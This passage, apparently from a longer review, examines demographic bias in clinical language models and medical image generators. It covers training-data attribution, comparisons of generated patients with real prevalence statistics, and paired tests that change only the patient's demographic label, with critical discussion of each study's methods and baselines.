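*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced an open healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text. In a test of opioid prescribing, the healthcare-trained models overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, among others, and underprescribed for elderly patients. The web-trained models showed different patterns. The choice of training text therefore appears to affect demographic bias, though specialised medical text did not remove it. The comparison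 does not show which passages caused the bias.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Tracing tools work in the opposite direction, starting from one output and looking for the training examples behind it. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data in five steps:

1. Find the longest word sequences in the output that also appear word for word in the training data.
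2. Keep the most distinctive ones, as judged by how rare their words are. The number kept is 5% of the output's length in tokens, or 23 sequences for a typical output of 458 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each sequence.
4. Merge overlapping sequences and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers indexed the training data in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

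This works well for a distinctive quotation but poorly for a demographic bias. If a model writes "the patient is a 34-year-old Black woman" too often, the choice of "Black woman" probably reflects many documents, and the second step would probably discard such a common phrase. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

Exact matching also fails when text is paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first after names in the code had changed, because each new name broke up the matching sequence. *DebugLM* (2026) reports that ranking documents by shared vocabulary failed completely on one set of very short answers. It instead proposes training the model with tags that identify the source of each example, which helps only if developers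 plan for it before training.

Influence functions aim at causes. The ideal test would remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, repeating this for every example is usually infeasible. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model instead. If g is the slope of the loss on a training example, h the slope of the loss on the output of interest, and H the matrix of the training loss's curvatures, then giving the example slightly more weight changes the loss on that output at the rate

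influence = −hᵀ H⁻¹ g

Suppose, for example, that a model's only weight is its estimate of the share of women among 100 patient records, 66 of which describe women, and that training minimises the squared error. The formula predicts that removing one woman's record will lower the estimate by 0.34 / 100, from 66% to 65.66%. Retraining without that record gives 65 / 99, which is also 65.66% to two decimal places.

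The example also shows why the method works poorly for dataset bias. All 66 women's records have the same influence, so the bias can't be traced to any one of them. The estimates are also reliable only for small changes. Adding them up for all 66 records predicts that removing every woman would lower the share to about 44%, but it would actually fall to zero.

Liu and colleagues consider influence functions too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes a related method that trains one copy of the model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The method still requires running both copies on every candidate example.

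Estimates of how much each training example influences a model may not match what happens when developers change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) had more success, using the scores to select data that made models more or less likely to behave harmfully after retraining. But the scores did not show what the influential examples had in common, and the top examples differed between models.

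Randomness in training also limits what tracing can establish about a single model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that standard methods ignore the differences between models trained on the same dataset. They propose estimating how a training example changes the distribution of outputs across training runs. For a rare bias that appears in only some runs, this would be more informative than an explanation of one run.

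Retraining a model without an entire source avoids these approximations. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 language models whose training differed only in the mix of data. Removing Reddit from one mix brought gender bias closer to neutral on two tests, but racial bias moved in opposite directions on the same tests. Combining two collections in a 25/75 ratio produced a stereotype score of 63.5%, higher than either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Differences this small may partly reflect chance, since changing only the random seed in a smaller model gave the same score a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that removing one biased source will reduce every bias.

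### What an auditor can infer without the data

When the training data are secret, an auditor can search a public collection that probably overlaps with them. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4 in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, using RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model. They counted racial and gender terms near mentions of 18 diseases and compared the counts with patient cases written by GPT-4, which over-represent some groups.

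GPT-4's outputs only partly matched the public text. For Black patients with hypertension and Asian patients with hepatitis B, the text was biased in the same direction as GPT-4, but much less strongly. GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although the text underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the model may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or may link a group to a disease through a third factor such as poverty. GPT-4's real training data or its post-training could also explain the differences.

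Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those racial terms, 46% were terms for Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. One explanation is that the word "black" often refers to a colour. Another is that writers tend to mention race only when a person is not white, much as LAION's captions tend to specify that a mechanic is female. If so, a prompt that requires the model to state each patient's race may lead it to draw on this unrepresentative 8%. The model could then over-represent Black patients by reproducing a pattern in the text, even though this would look like amplification if its outputs were compared with all the patients the text describes.

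When a model's training data are secret, comparing its outputs with a public substitute can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that the training data contain the same pattern. A mismatch between the outputs and the substitute is informative only to the extent that the substitute resembles the training data. The outputs can still be compared with the other two baselines, real patients and a stated norm.

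Without releasing any records, developers could publish the number of training passages about women and men for each disease, with separate counts for passages that resemble common prompts. In the earlier example, 90% of the outputs showed women. If women were the subject of 70% of all the training passages about the disease but 90% of those resembling the prompt, the auditor would have good evidence that the model was reproducing a bias in the text rather than amplifying it.

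## Comparisons of outputs with real patient populations

An auditor with no access to a model's weights or training data can prompt it to generate many patients with the same disease and compare them with medical statistics. This works on any product that accepts prompts, including the commercial ones that doctors and teachers use. The comparison measures how much the outputs differ from the real population, but it can't show whether the model copied that difference from its training data or added to it.

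### Patient cases written by GPT-4

*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later studies. The researchers asked GPT-4 for short descriptions of patients with one of 18 conditions, running each of ten differently worded prompts 100 times per condition. The resulting 1,000 cases per condition gave them at least an 80% chance of detecting a 7-percentage-point difference from US figures.

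GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis cases that stated a gender (911 of 935). The disease is more common in women, but they made up only 69% of the people diagnosed in one Minnesota county between 1995 and 2007, according to a study summarised by the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center. Even if all 65 cases without a stated gender described men, women would still make up 91% of GPT-4's patients. A student who took the cases as representative would conclude that women are 38 times as likely as men to get the disease, whereas the Minnesota figures imply a ratio of roughly 2.2.

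Other conditions showed similar exaggeration. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 97% of the patients GPT-4 described were Black and 84% were women, though both groups do have a higher risk. GPT-4 also described too many men with COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally. Hispanic and Asian patients appeared too rarely in general, but too often in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

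Sampling settings cannot explain much of this. Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and saw no substantial change when they tried temperatures from 0 to 1. If a single word determined the patient's gender, GPT-4 would still have described women in about 93% of the arthritis cases at a temperature of 1.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on many medical tests. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes the patients these models generate more realistic. The team, at Flinders University in Australia, had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generate patients with the 18 conditions used by Zack and colleagues, and told both models to assume an American population. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs compared among the 36,000 cases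 shared more than 80% of their words, so the cases were not copies of one another.

| Difference from American figures | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients, median excess | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Conditions with a racial group more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

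For one condition, DeepSeek-R1 overstated the share of Black patients by 81 percentage points, which means that at least 81% of its generated patients were Black, compared with at most 19% of real patients. Each model also understated the share of women by 47 points for one condition. Docking and colleagues report that the models consistently exaggerated the majority gender's share. If they did so here, women made up almost half of the real patients and at most 3% of the generated ones.

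One explanation is that the models describe a typical patient instead of drawing one at random. If 60% of patients are women, the typical patient is a woman, and a model asked 1,000 times for a typical patient will describe 1,000 women, even if it can also state the correct percentage. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 cases, a sample they treat as exploratory, and found that it justified the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures.

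The racial group with the highest rate of a disease is often not the one with the most patients. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A, which makes up 12% of the population, and 10% of group B, which makes up 60%. Group A has twice the rate but accounts for only 29% of the patients in the two groups. A model that always picks the group in which the disease is "more prevalent" will write about group A every time.

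The comparison with GPT-4 does not prove that reasoning makes the bias worse. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning the model with their own prompts. They argue that naming the United States in the prompts should have brought the newer models closer to American figures, which would make the comparison conservative. But when Zack and colleagues added the country to GPT-4's prompts, the patients it generated hardly changed.

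### Three Chinese language models

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared cases generated by Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan with national Chinese data. They covered only hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B, but added education, income and health insurance to the usual attributes. They kept 8,289 of the 9,000 cases, discarding those that left out required details or described patients outside China.

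The paper's summary describes all three models as consistently over-representing men and people with high incomes and good education. The results for each model are less uniform. Ernie produced too many patients with low incomes and little education for both hypertension and diabetes, while Qwen and Baichuan produced too few. For diabetes, the opposite errors nearly cancel out:

| Diabetes patients | National data | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan | Average of the three models |
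|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 32.5% |

When Liu and colleagues pooled the models, they found no significant bias in education or ethnicity for diabetes. But no model was within 18 points of the true figure for education, and Baichuan generated no ethnic minority patients for any of the three diseases.

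Some errors ran in the same direction. About 22% of real hepatitis B patients are highly educated, compared with 38% of the patients generated by Ernie, 85% by Baichuan and 92% by Qwen. Ernie overstated the share of men for every disease, most of all for hypertension (79%, compared with 42% of real patients). Since the three models' outputs differ so much for the same population, their shared language cannot be the whole explanation.

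### Generated photographs of patients

For images, people have to judge the demographics of the person shown. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]" to generate 9,060 pictures with Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. They planned 80 images of each of 29 diseases from each product, but Firefly refused prompts for two of the diseases and Bing began refusing prompts for another after 20 images.

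Fourteen of the diseases mainly affect one age group, sex or part of the world. They include prostate cancer and pyloric stenosis, a blockage of the stomach in infants. The other 15, such as HIV infection, schizophrenia and obesity, carry a stigma. Twelve raters practised together on a separate set of images. Two of them then judged each picture independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Agreement was high for sex (Cohen's kappa of 0.96) and lower for age (0.79).

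Wiegand and colleagues graded each result as accurate, imprecise or wrong. For sex, they compared the ratio of women to men in the images with the real ratio. They graded a result as accurate if the two ratios differed by less than a factor of 1.5, and as wrong if they differed by more than a factor of 3. This rule accepts a wider range of percentages near an even split than near the extremes. If half of the real patients are women, any share between 40% and 60% counts as accurate, but if 95% are women, the share has to be between about 93% and 97%.

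For race, the study added up the differences between the generated images and real patients across all groups, and accepted a total below 50. Firefly's images of pyloric stenosis scored 86, mostly because 79% of the patients in them were White, compared with 36% of real patients. The total counts each misplaced patient twice, once as an excess in one group and once as a shortfall in another, so a score of 86 means that 43% of the generated patients would have to change group to match the real population. Under the threshold of 50, a generator could misplace almost a quarter of its patients and still count as accurate.

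Of more than 100 combinations of disease and product, only two were accurate on age, sex and race together. Both were from Meta, for multiple sclerosis and liver cirrhosis. Midjourney correctly showed the defining feature, such as children for pyloric stenosis, for 9 of the 14 diseases with a distinctive pattern, and Firefly did so for only 2. The generators were not clearly more accurate for common diseases than for rare ones.

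White patients made up 87% of the images from Firefly, 78% from Midjourney, 68% from Bing and 28% from Meta, compared with 20% in the pooled patient data. That 20% is close to a worldwide baseline. For a hospital in the United States, where most people are White, Meta's 28% might be too low and Bing's 68% might be close to the real share. Wiegand and colleagues found no sign that the generators linked stigmatised diseases with people of colour in particular.

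The overall share of men looked realistic, at 42% to 55% of the images compared with 52% of real patients. But Firefly, Meta and to some extent Midjourney showed both men and women with prostate cancer, eclampsia (seizures linked to pregnancy), premenstrual syndrome and haemophilia B, which occurs mainly in men. There are far too few trans patients, such as trans women with prostate cancer, to account for these results.

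The raters judged 88% to 96% of the patients in the images to be of normal weight and 3% to 5% to be overweight. In the general population, 63% of people are of normal weight. Obesity was one of the 29 diseases, so its images made up about 3.4% of the total. The share judged overweight is therefore close to what would result if the generators drew heavier people only when the prompt named obesity. However, weight is hard to judge from a face, and the baseline describes the whole population, not people with these diseases.

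For the stigmatised diseases, all four products depicted women as younger than men. The real age difference between male and female patients varies by disease, so Wiegand and colleagues draw no conclusion from this. They also report that Bing and Meta depicted women as heavier than men. The test statistics for that result are identical to those for age, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

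### Over-correction in practice

Wiegand and colleagues suggest that pictures of women with prostate cancer may be a side effect of attempts to reduce bias. A developer who wants more women in pictures of engineers might make the model show men and women equally often, whatever the prompt. The low share of White patients in Meta's pictures also fits this explanation.

The study cannot confirm that bias corrections made the generators show both sexes with prostate cancer, because a generator that had never learned which sex gets the disease would also show both. Firefly's results fit the correction explanation less well than Meta's. Firefly mixed the sexes but had the highest share of White patients, so any correction would have had to change the patients' sex while barely affecting their race. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the same model with its corrections switched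 off, and only the companies can do that.

When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it over-corrected, over-representing women and Black patients across all the diseases. Telling it to consider each disease's prevalence made little difference. Supplying demographic data may work better. *Towards representative GenAI in health professions education* reports that both simulated patients and clinical images matched national benchmarks much more closely after the researchers added such data to the prompts. Other researchers try to remove such skews by editing a model's internals.

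Pictures of doctors provide more circumstantial evidence. Choi and colleagues generated 300 images of specialists in adult critical care and 300 in paediatric critical care with each of three products:

| Doctors shown | US workforce | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, adult care | 27.3% | 78.3% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Women, paediatric care | 49.6% | 77.3% | 20.7% | 60.3% |
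| Non-White, adult care | 45.6% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Non-White, paediatric care | 36.5% | 88.3% | 53.0% | 46.0% |

The real share of women is much higher in paediatric care, and their share was also higher there in the images from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In DALL-E 3's images, it hardly changed between the specialties. A general instruction to diversify people would produce this pattern, because it would apply equally to every specialty. If such an instruction exists, it raises the share of women above both their share of the workforce and 50%. Unusual training data could also be the cause.

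### Doubtful baselines and changing products

The "true" figures in these studies vary in quality. Zack and colleagues cite a study of one health system's members for rheumatoid arthritis and, for endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), a study of deaths. People who die of a disease may differ from those who live with it. Wiegand and colleagues found no clear figures for cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, so they used data on gallbladder and biliary diseases in general.

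Better statistics might change the conclusion about a gap of 5 points, but they would not close the 28-point gap between 69% and 97%. Docking and colleagues counted only differences above 20 points as practically important, and they reached the same conclusions with thresholds of 10 and 30 points. However, they reused Zack and colleagues' American figures as the baseline, so the two studies share any mistakes in it, and their agreement does not make the baseline more reliable.

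Products also change faster than journals publish. Docking and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in August 2025, but by the time the journal version appeared in May 2026, both developers had newer models. Wiegand and colleagues combined images made in February and October 2024, so if a product changed in between, their results would average two versions of it. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the results of such studies can't be pooled because their prompts, model versions and outcome measures differ, and that rankings of platforms quickly go out of date.

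Even results for the same version can conflict. Choi and colleagues found too few women in Midjourney 6.0's images of critical care doctors, whereas an earlier study by Gisselbaek and colleagues found too many. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prompts or the workforce data may have differed. Different workforce data are unlikely to explain the conflict, because a 9.3% share of women in the images would be too high only if the real share were even lower. It is more likely that the prompts differed, or that the company changed the product without changing its version number.

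Labelling adds to the uncertainty. For Midjourney's images of adult critical care doctors, Choi and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of only 0.44, although the paper reports disagreements below 3%. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because kappa would have been about 0.8 or higher if the raters had disagreed about the sex of fewer than 3% of these doctors. *Generative AI in Medicine* dropped its statistical analysis of race because the raters were too unsure of their labels.

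Small samples can hide a bias. The same paper describes a study by Lin and colleagues that used 12 images per specialty and found no significant difference in ethnicity between generated faces and real trainees. With 12 images, the 95% confidence interval around a share of 50% runs from 21% to 79%, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. Most studies of generated clinicians also cover a single specialty, according to *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, which makes it hard to know how well their results apply to other specialties.

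None of these improvements would show whether a model reproduces the bias in its training data or amplifies it. Textbooks and exam questions often describe a typical patient, so 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis cases in GPT-4's training data may have been about women. GPT-4 would then have reproduced that proportion exactly.

### Whether outputs should match real prevalence

All of these studies treat a departure from real figures as a fault. There is a good case for doing so in teaching, because doctors use age, sex and ancestry to judge which diagnoses are likely. Zack and colleagues warn that cases like those GPT-4 generated could lead doctors to overestimate the risk of sarcoidosis in Black women and underestimate it in everyone else. Wiegand and colleagues regard matching real epidemiology as the first requirement for pictures of patients.

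Outputs that match patient statistics can still leave some patients out. If a group makes up 5% of the people with a disease, a set of ten teaching cases drawn at random has a 60% chance of containing nobody from that group. A teacher may reasonably include such a patient so that students learn to recognise the disease in them. Official figures can also reflect who gets diagnosed. If doctors often miss a disease in women, students who learn from a model's cases that match the recorded ones will learn to expect the disease in men.

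The argument for diversity is stronger for pictures of doctors, which no one uses to make a diagnosis. In an accurate set of pictures of adult critical care specialists, about a quarter would be women. Choi and colleagues worry that generated images may discourage trainees from under-represented groups. *Generative AI in Medicine* calls for pictures that reflect the more diverse generation now in training.

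Gandhi and colleagues take a third position, that the right benchmark depends on what the picture is for. Someone illustrating a report on the profession needs accurate shares, while a recruitment campaign may want broader representation, but both may type the same prompt. Wiegand and colleagues propose that image generators either ask whether the user wants the disease's real characteristics represented or supply the scientific data. That would help a user who makes a set of pictures. A single picture of a patient with rheumatoid arthritis cannot match a 69% share, and it would not be a mistake to show either a man or a woman.

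The dispute concerns collections of outputs more than single ones. If a thousand teachers each ask a model for one case of a disease and every case describes a woman, no single teacher has reason to complain, but none of their students will see a case of a man with the disease. A developer could prevent this by choosing the patient's sex at random, in proportion to published figures, before the model writes the case. Teachers could still request a particular patient.

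## Tests that change only the patient's demographic label

In a paired test, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the patient's demographic description, for example from "a 47-year-old White male" to "a 47-year-old Black male". Any consistent difference in the answers must therefore come from the changed words. Comparing generated patients with medical statistics shows only which patients a model depicts. How the model responds to a patient described in the prompt matters more when a hospital uses it to rank emergency cases or suggest treatment.

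The baseline is a stated norm that both versions should receive the same answer, so the test requires no population statistics. Like the comparison with real patients, it can't show where a bias came from.

### Flip rate and directional ratio

Suppose researchers present 100 cases to a model, once with a male patient and once with a female one, and the model decides whether to send the patient to the emergency department:

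| | Woman sent | Woman not sent |
|---|---|---|
| **Man sent** | 40 | 12 |
| **Man not sent** | 4 | 44 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes, here 16 out of 100, or 16%. The directional ratio compares the number of flips in each direction. The model sent only the man in 12 pairs and only the woman in 4, so the ratio is 12:4. In total it sent 52 men and 44 women, a gap of 8 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two kinds of flip (12 − 4 = 8 out of 100 pairs).

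Any of these figures can mislead on its own. If eight decisions had flipped in each direction, the gap would be zero even though one decision in six had changed. A ratio of 2:0 looks extreme but involves only two patients in a hundred.

### Separating bias from randomness

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. If a model sends a certain patient to the emergency department 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A 16% flip rate after changing the demographic label is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

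The directional ratio is more informative, because randomness alone would produce an even split on average. If the label had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12:4 would still occur about 8% of the time, but a split of 120:40 would almost never occur.

Repeated sampling separates the label's effect from randomness more directly. Researchers run each version many times and compare how often each decision occurs. They can also compare pairs of runs of the same version to measure how often the decision flips through randomness alone. Liu and colleagues, whose Chinese patient cases appeared earlier, also gave their three models 19 clinical cases in 32 versions each. Each version had a different combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, and they ran every prompt 25 times.

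Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness in a model's answers but may not remove it. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, note that several commercial services do not guarantee identical answers even then. They ran 192 cases on eight models at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and the diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. If changing the demographic label changed 2% or 3% of diagnoses, that effect would be hard to distinguish from the 2.5% that differed between these runs.

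Running one case a thousand times measures the label's effect on that case very precisely, but measuring its effect on cases with other symptoms requires running those cases too.

### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Their decisions on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation sometimes changed with the patient's background. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

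*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the study, also reports that the models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported.

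Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness. With 1.7 million outputs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so their size matters more than their significance. A relative increase does not show the absolute change, because a sixfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%.

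*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applies Omar and colleagues' benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. The test used 100 cases with 20 labels. The tool's decisions on triage, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but its advice on mental health screening was not. It recommended screening for 9% of patients with no demographic label, 22% to 24% of those labelled transgender, 47% of Black transgender women and 78% to 87% of homeless patients.

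Mental health also stood out in a test of digestive complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases, each in 34 versions, and asked four questions about the type of bowel disease, further tests, endoscopy and referral for mental health care. Answers about mental health referral often differed substantially between versions. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabelled ones, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, they would refer about 29% of Black homeless patients and 27% of low-income patients, a much smaller effect than the one in OpenEvidence.

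Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness than the general population, so some additional screening may be reasonable, but none of these tests established how much.

### Young women with a persistent headache

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, examined a single set of symptoms. The patient reports two weeks of constant headache that painkillers do not relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These are signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong varied only the patient's age and gender, and ran each of the seven versions 30 times on each of three models, for 630 trials in total. The models had to name a diagnosis and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

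| Share sent to the emergency room | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Women, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Men, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Women, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Men, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Women, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps at age 25. If we matched each of Claude's answers for a 25-year-old man with a random answer for a woman of that age, the flip rate would be about 90%, with almost every flip in the man's favour. The evidence is weakest for Gemini, where chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. (The paper's abstract puts this probability below 0.1% for all three models, which its results contradict.) At age 38, the gap for GPT-5.4-mini was not statistically significant.

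Wong attributes the gaps to differences in diagnosis. The models often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), raised pressure in the skull with no identifiable cause, which doctors usually manage outside the emergency room. For men, they gave more weight to a tumour or other mass. Claude mentioned IIH in every answer for 25-year-olds of both sexes, but for men it also listed a mass in 97% of answers and recommended the emergency room in the same share.

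But the diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of 38-year-old women and still recommended the emergency room for all of them. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its diagnoses for 25-year-old women and recommended the emergency room for none of them. Wong did not test the causal link directly, which would require stating the diagnosis in the prompt and changing only the patient's gender.

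### When a demographic difference is justified

IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and it mainly affects women of childbearing age. A doctor who ignored this would make worse diagnoses, so a model that considers IIH sooner in a young woman is using correct medical knowledge. Wong accepts this but objects to the lower urgency. IIH can permanently damage sight without prompt treatment, so in Wong's view both possible diagnoses call for urgent investigation.

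The disagreement is about which probability should drive the decision. The chance that a patient needs emergency care is

P(emergency) = P(tumour) × P(emergency if tumour) + P(IIH) × P(emergency if IIH)

In this invented example, a tumour is the cause for two-thirds of young men with these symptoms and one-fifth of young women, and IIH accounts for the rest. Suppose also that 90% of patients with a tumour need emergency care:

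| Patients with IIH who need emergency care | Men who need emergency care | Women who need emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 74% |
| 10% | 63% | 26% |

A hospital that refers everyone whose chance is above 50% should refer both sexes in the first row but only men in the second. Gender therefore justifies a different decision only in the second row, even though it changes the most likely diagnosis in both.

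Wong argues that real patients resemble the first row but did not ask clinicians to judge the case. Wong acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't show whether the rate for men or for women is closer to correct. If a prompt appointment with a specialist is enough, the models sent too many men to the emergency room. The three permitted actions were also coarse, and many of the answers that recommended an appointment for women said it should be urgent.

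However, the models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10. One model sent none of the 38-year-old women to the emergency room and another sent all of them, so the three cannot all have been applying the same correct medical rule.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assume that any change in triage after a change to the patient's race or sex is bias, because the guidelines for the triage scale they use contain no demographic rules. They add that sex in particular may sometimes justify a different decision.

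Other studies ask experts whether the answers to each pair should differ. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, gave GPT-4o 84 pairs of questions about seriously ill patients who differed in ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these. Three palliative care doctors judged whether the ideal answers to each pair should differ. They said no in 91% of their judgements, and all three said no for 67 of the pairs. But their agreement beyond chance was poor (a kappa of 0.15), so they rarely agreed on which pairs should have different answers. Some pairs compared cancer with dementia or heart failure, which differ medically as well as socially.

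### Clear and ambiguous cases

A demographic label can influence a decision most when the symptoms are ambiguous. McCalla and colleagues tested this with descriptions of patients who had eating problems. One set clearly met the criteria for anorexia nervosa, while the other was vague enough to allow several diagnoses. They paired each description with 192 combinations of gender, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence, and asked each of ten models for a single diagnosis.

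For the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the label, so a hospital that tested only clear cases would have found no bias. For the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients and 7% of Latine patients.

The models' answers do not follow real background rates, which should count for more when symptoms are unclear and so could make some shift rational. Anorexia is more common in women, yet the models diagnosed it in 30% of men and 18% of women. They never diagnosed depression in White women in 720 answers, although doctors diagnose it more often in women than in men. Judging by the figures, they gave that diagnosis to about half of White men.

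These gaps may be larger or smaller in normal use. If a model must give only one diagnosis and assigns depression a slightly higher probability than anorexia, a small shift in those probabilities can reverse its answer. The ambiguous set also contained only three clinical descriptions, in different writing styles, so the thousands of answers cover few distinct situations.

Lee and colleagues gave seven models about 190 real emergency cases and asked for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each case had 12 versions, combining two sexes with six racial groups. GPT-4o-mini had one of the largest gaps, averaging 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men. Race had a significant effect in five models and sex in three.

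Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of either, although the paper's text describes bias in every model. The paper also reports that White men had the lowest priority in all seven models, but its figures show this for only three, and in one of those they tied for lowest.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. With reasoning, the effect of race was no longer significant in the two Claude models but remained significant in both versions of GPT-4o. Docking and colleagues had found severe demographic skews in the patients that reasoning models generate. The two results are compatible, because a model can rely on stereotypes when it has to assign a patient's race and still give race little weight when the case describes the symptoms.

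### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before reaching a decision, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether bias cancels out too. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model assessed each case separately, then exchanged answers over two rounds, and a final call to the model produced the team's decision. The study covered five models and four communication structures: the copies read all the others' answers, read only their two neighbours' answers in a ring, read only the previous copy's answer in a chain, or communicated only through a central copy.

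The first answers, before any discussion, already differed by race. Each figure below comes from 1,440 pairs and uses the median of the five copies' answers:

| Model | Flip rate | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127:26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93:24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99:11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80:25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63:26 |

The paper does not report how often two runs of the same version disagreed, so these flip rates combine bias and randomness. In one case, the Qwen3 team gave the White version triage levels of 4, 3 and 4 in three runs. But randomness cannot explain such lopsided ratios. If all the flips that favoured the White version were random, about as many in the other direction would be random too, leaving a net effect of 55 pairs (3.8%) for Qwen3 and 88 (6.1%) for Llama.

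Discussion did not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and structure three times. The average final decision was more urgent for Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and equal in the other three. But the gap was small. The largest average for any combination was 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about 8 of the 120 patients up by one level. The models' average error against the triage level in the hospital's records was more than ten times as large, at 0.7 to 1.0 levels.

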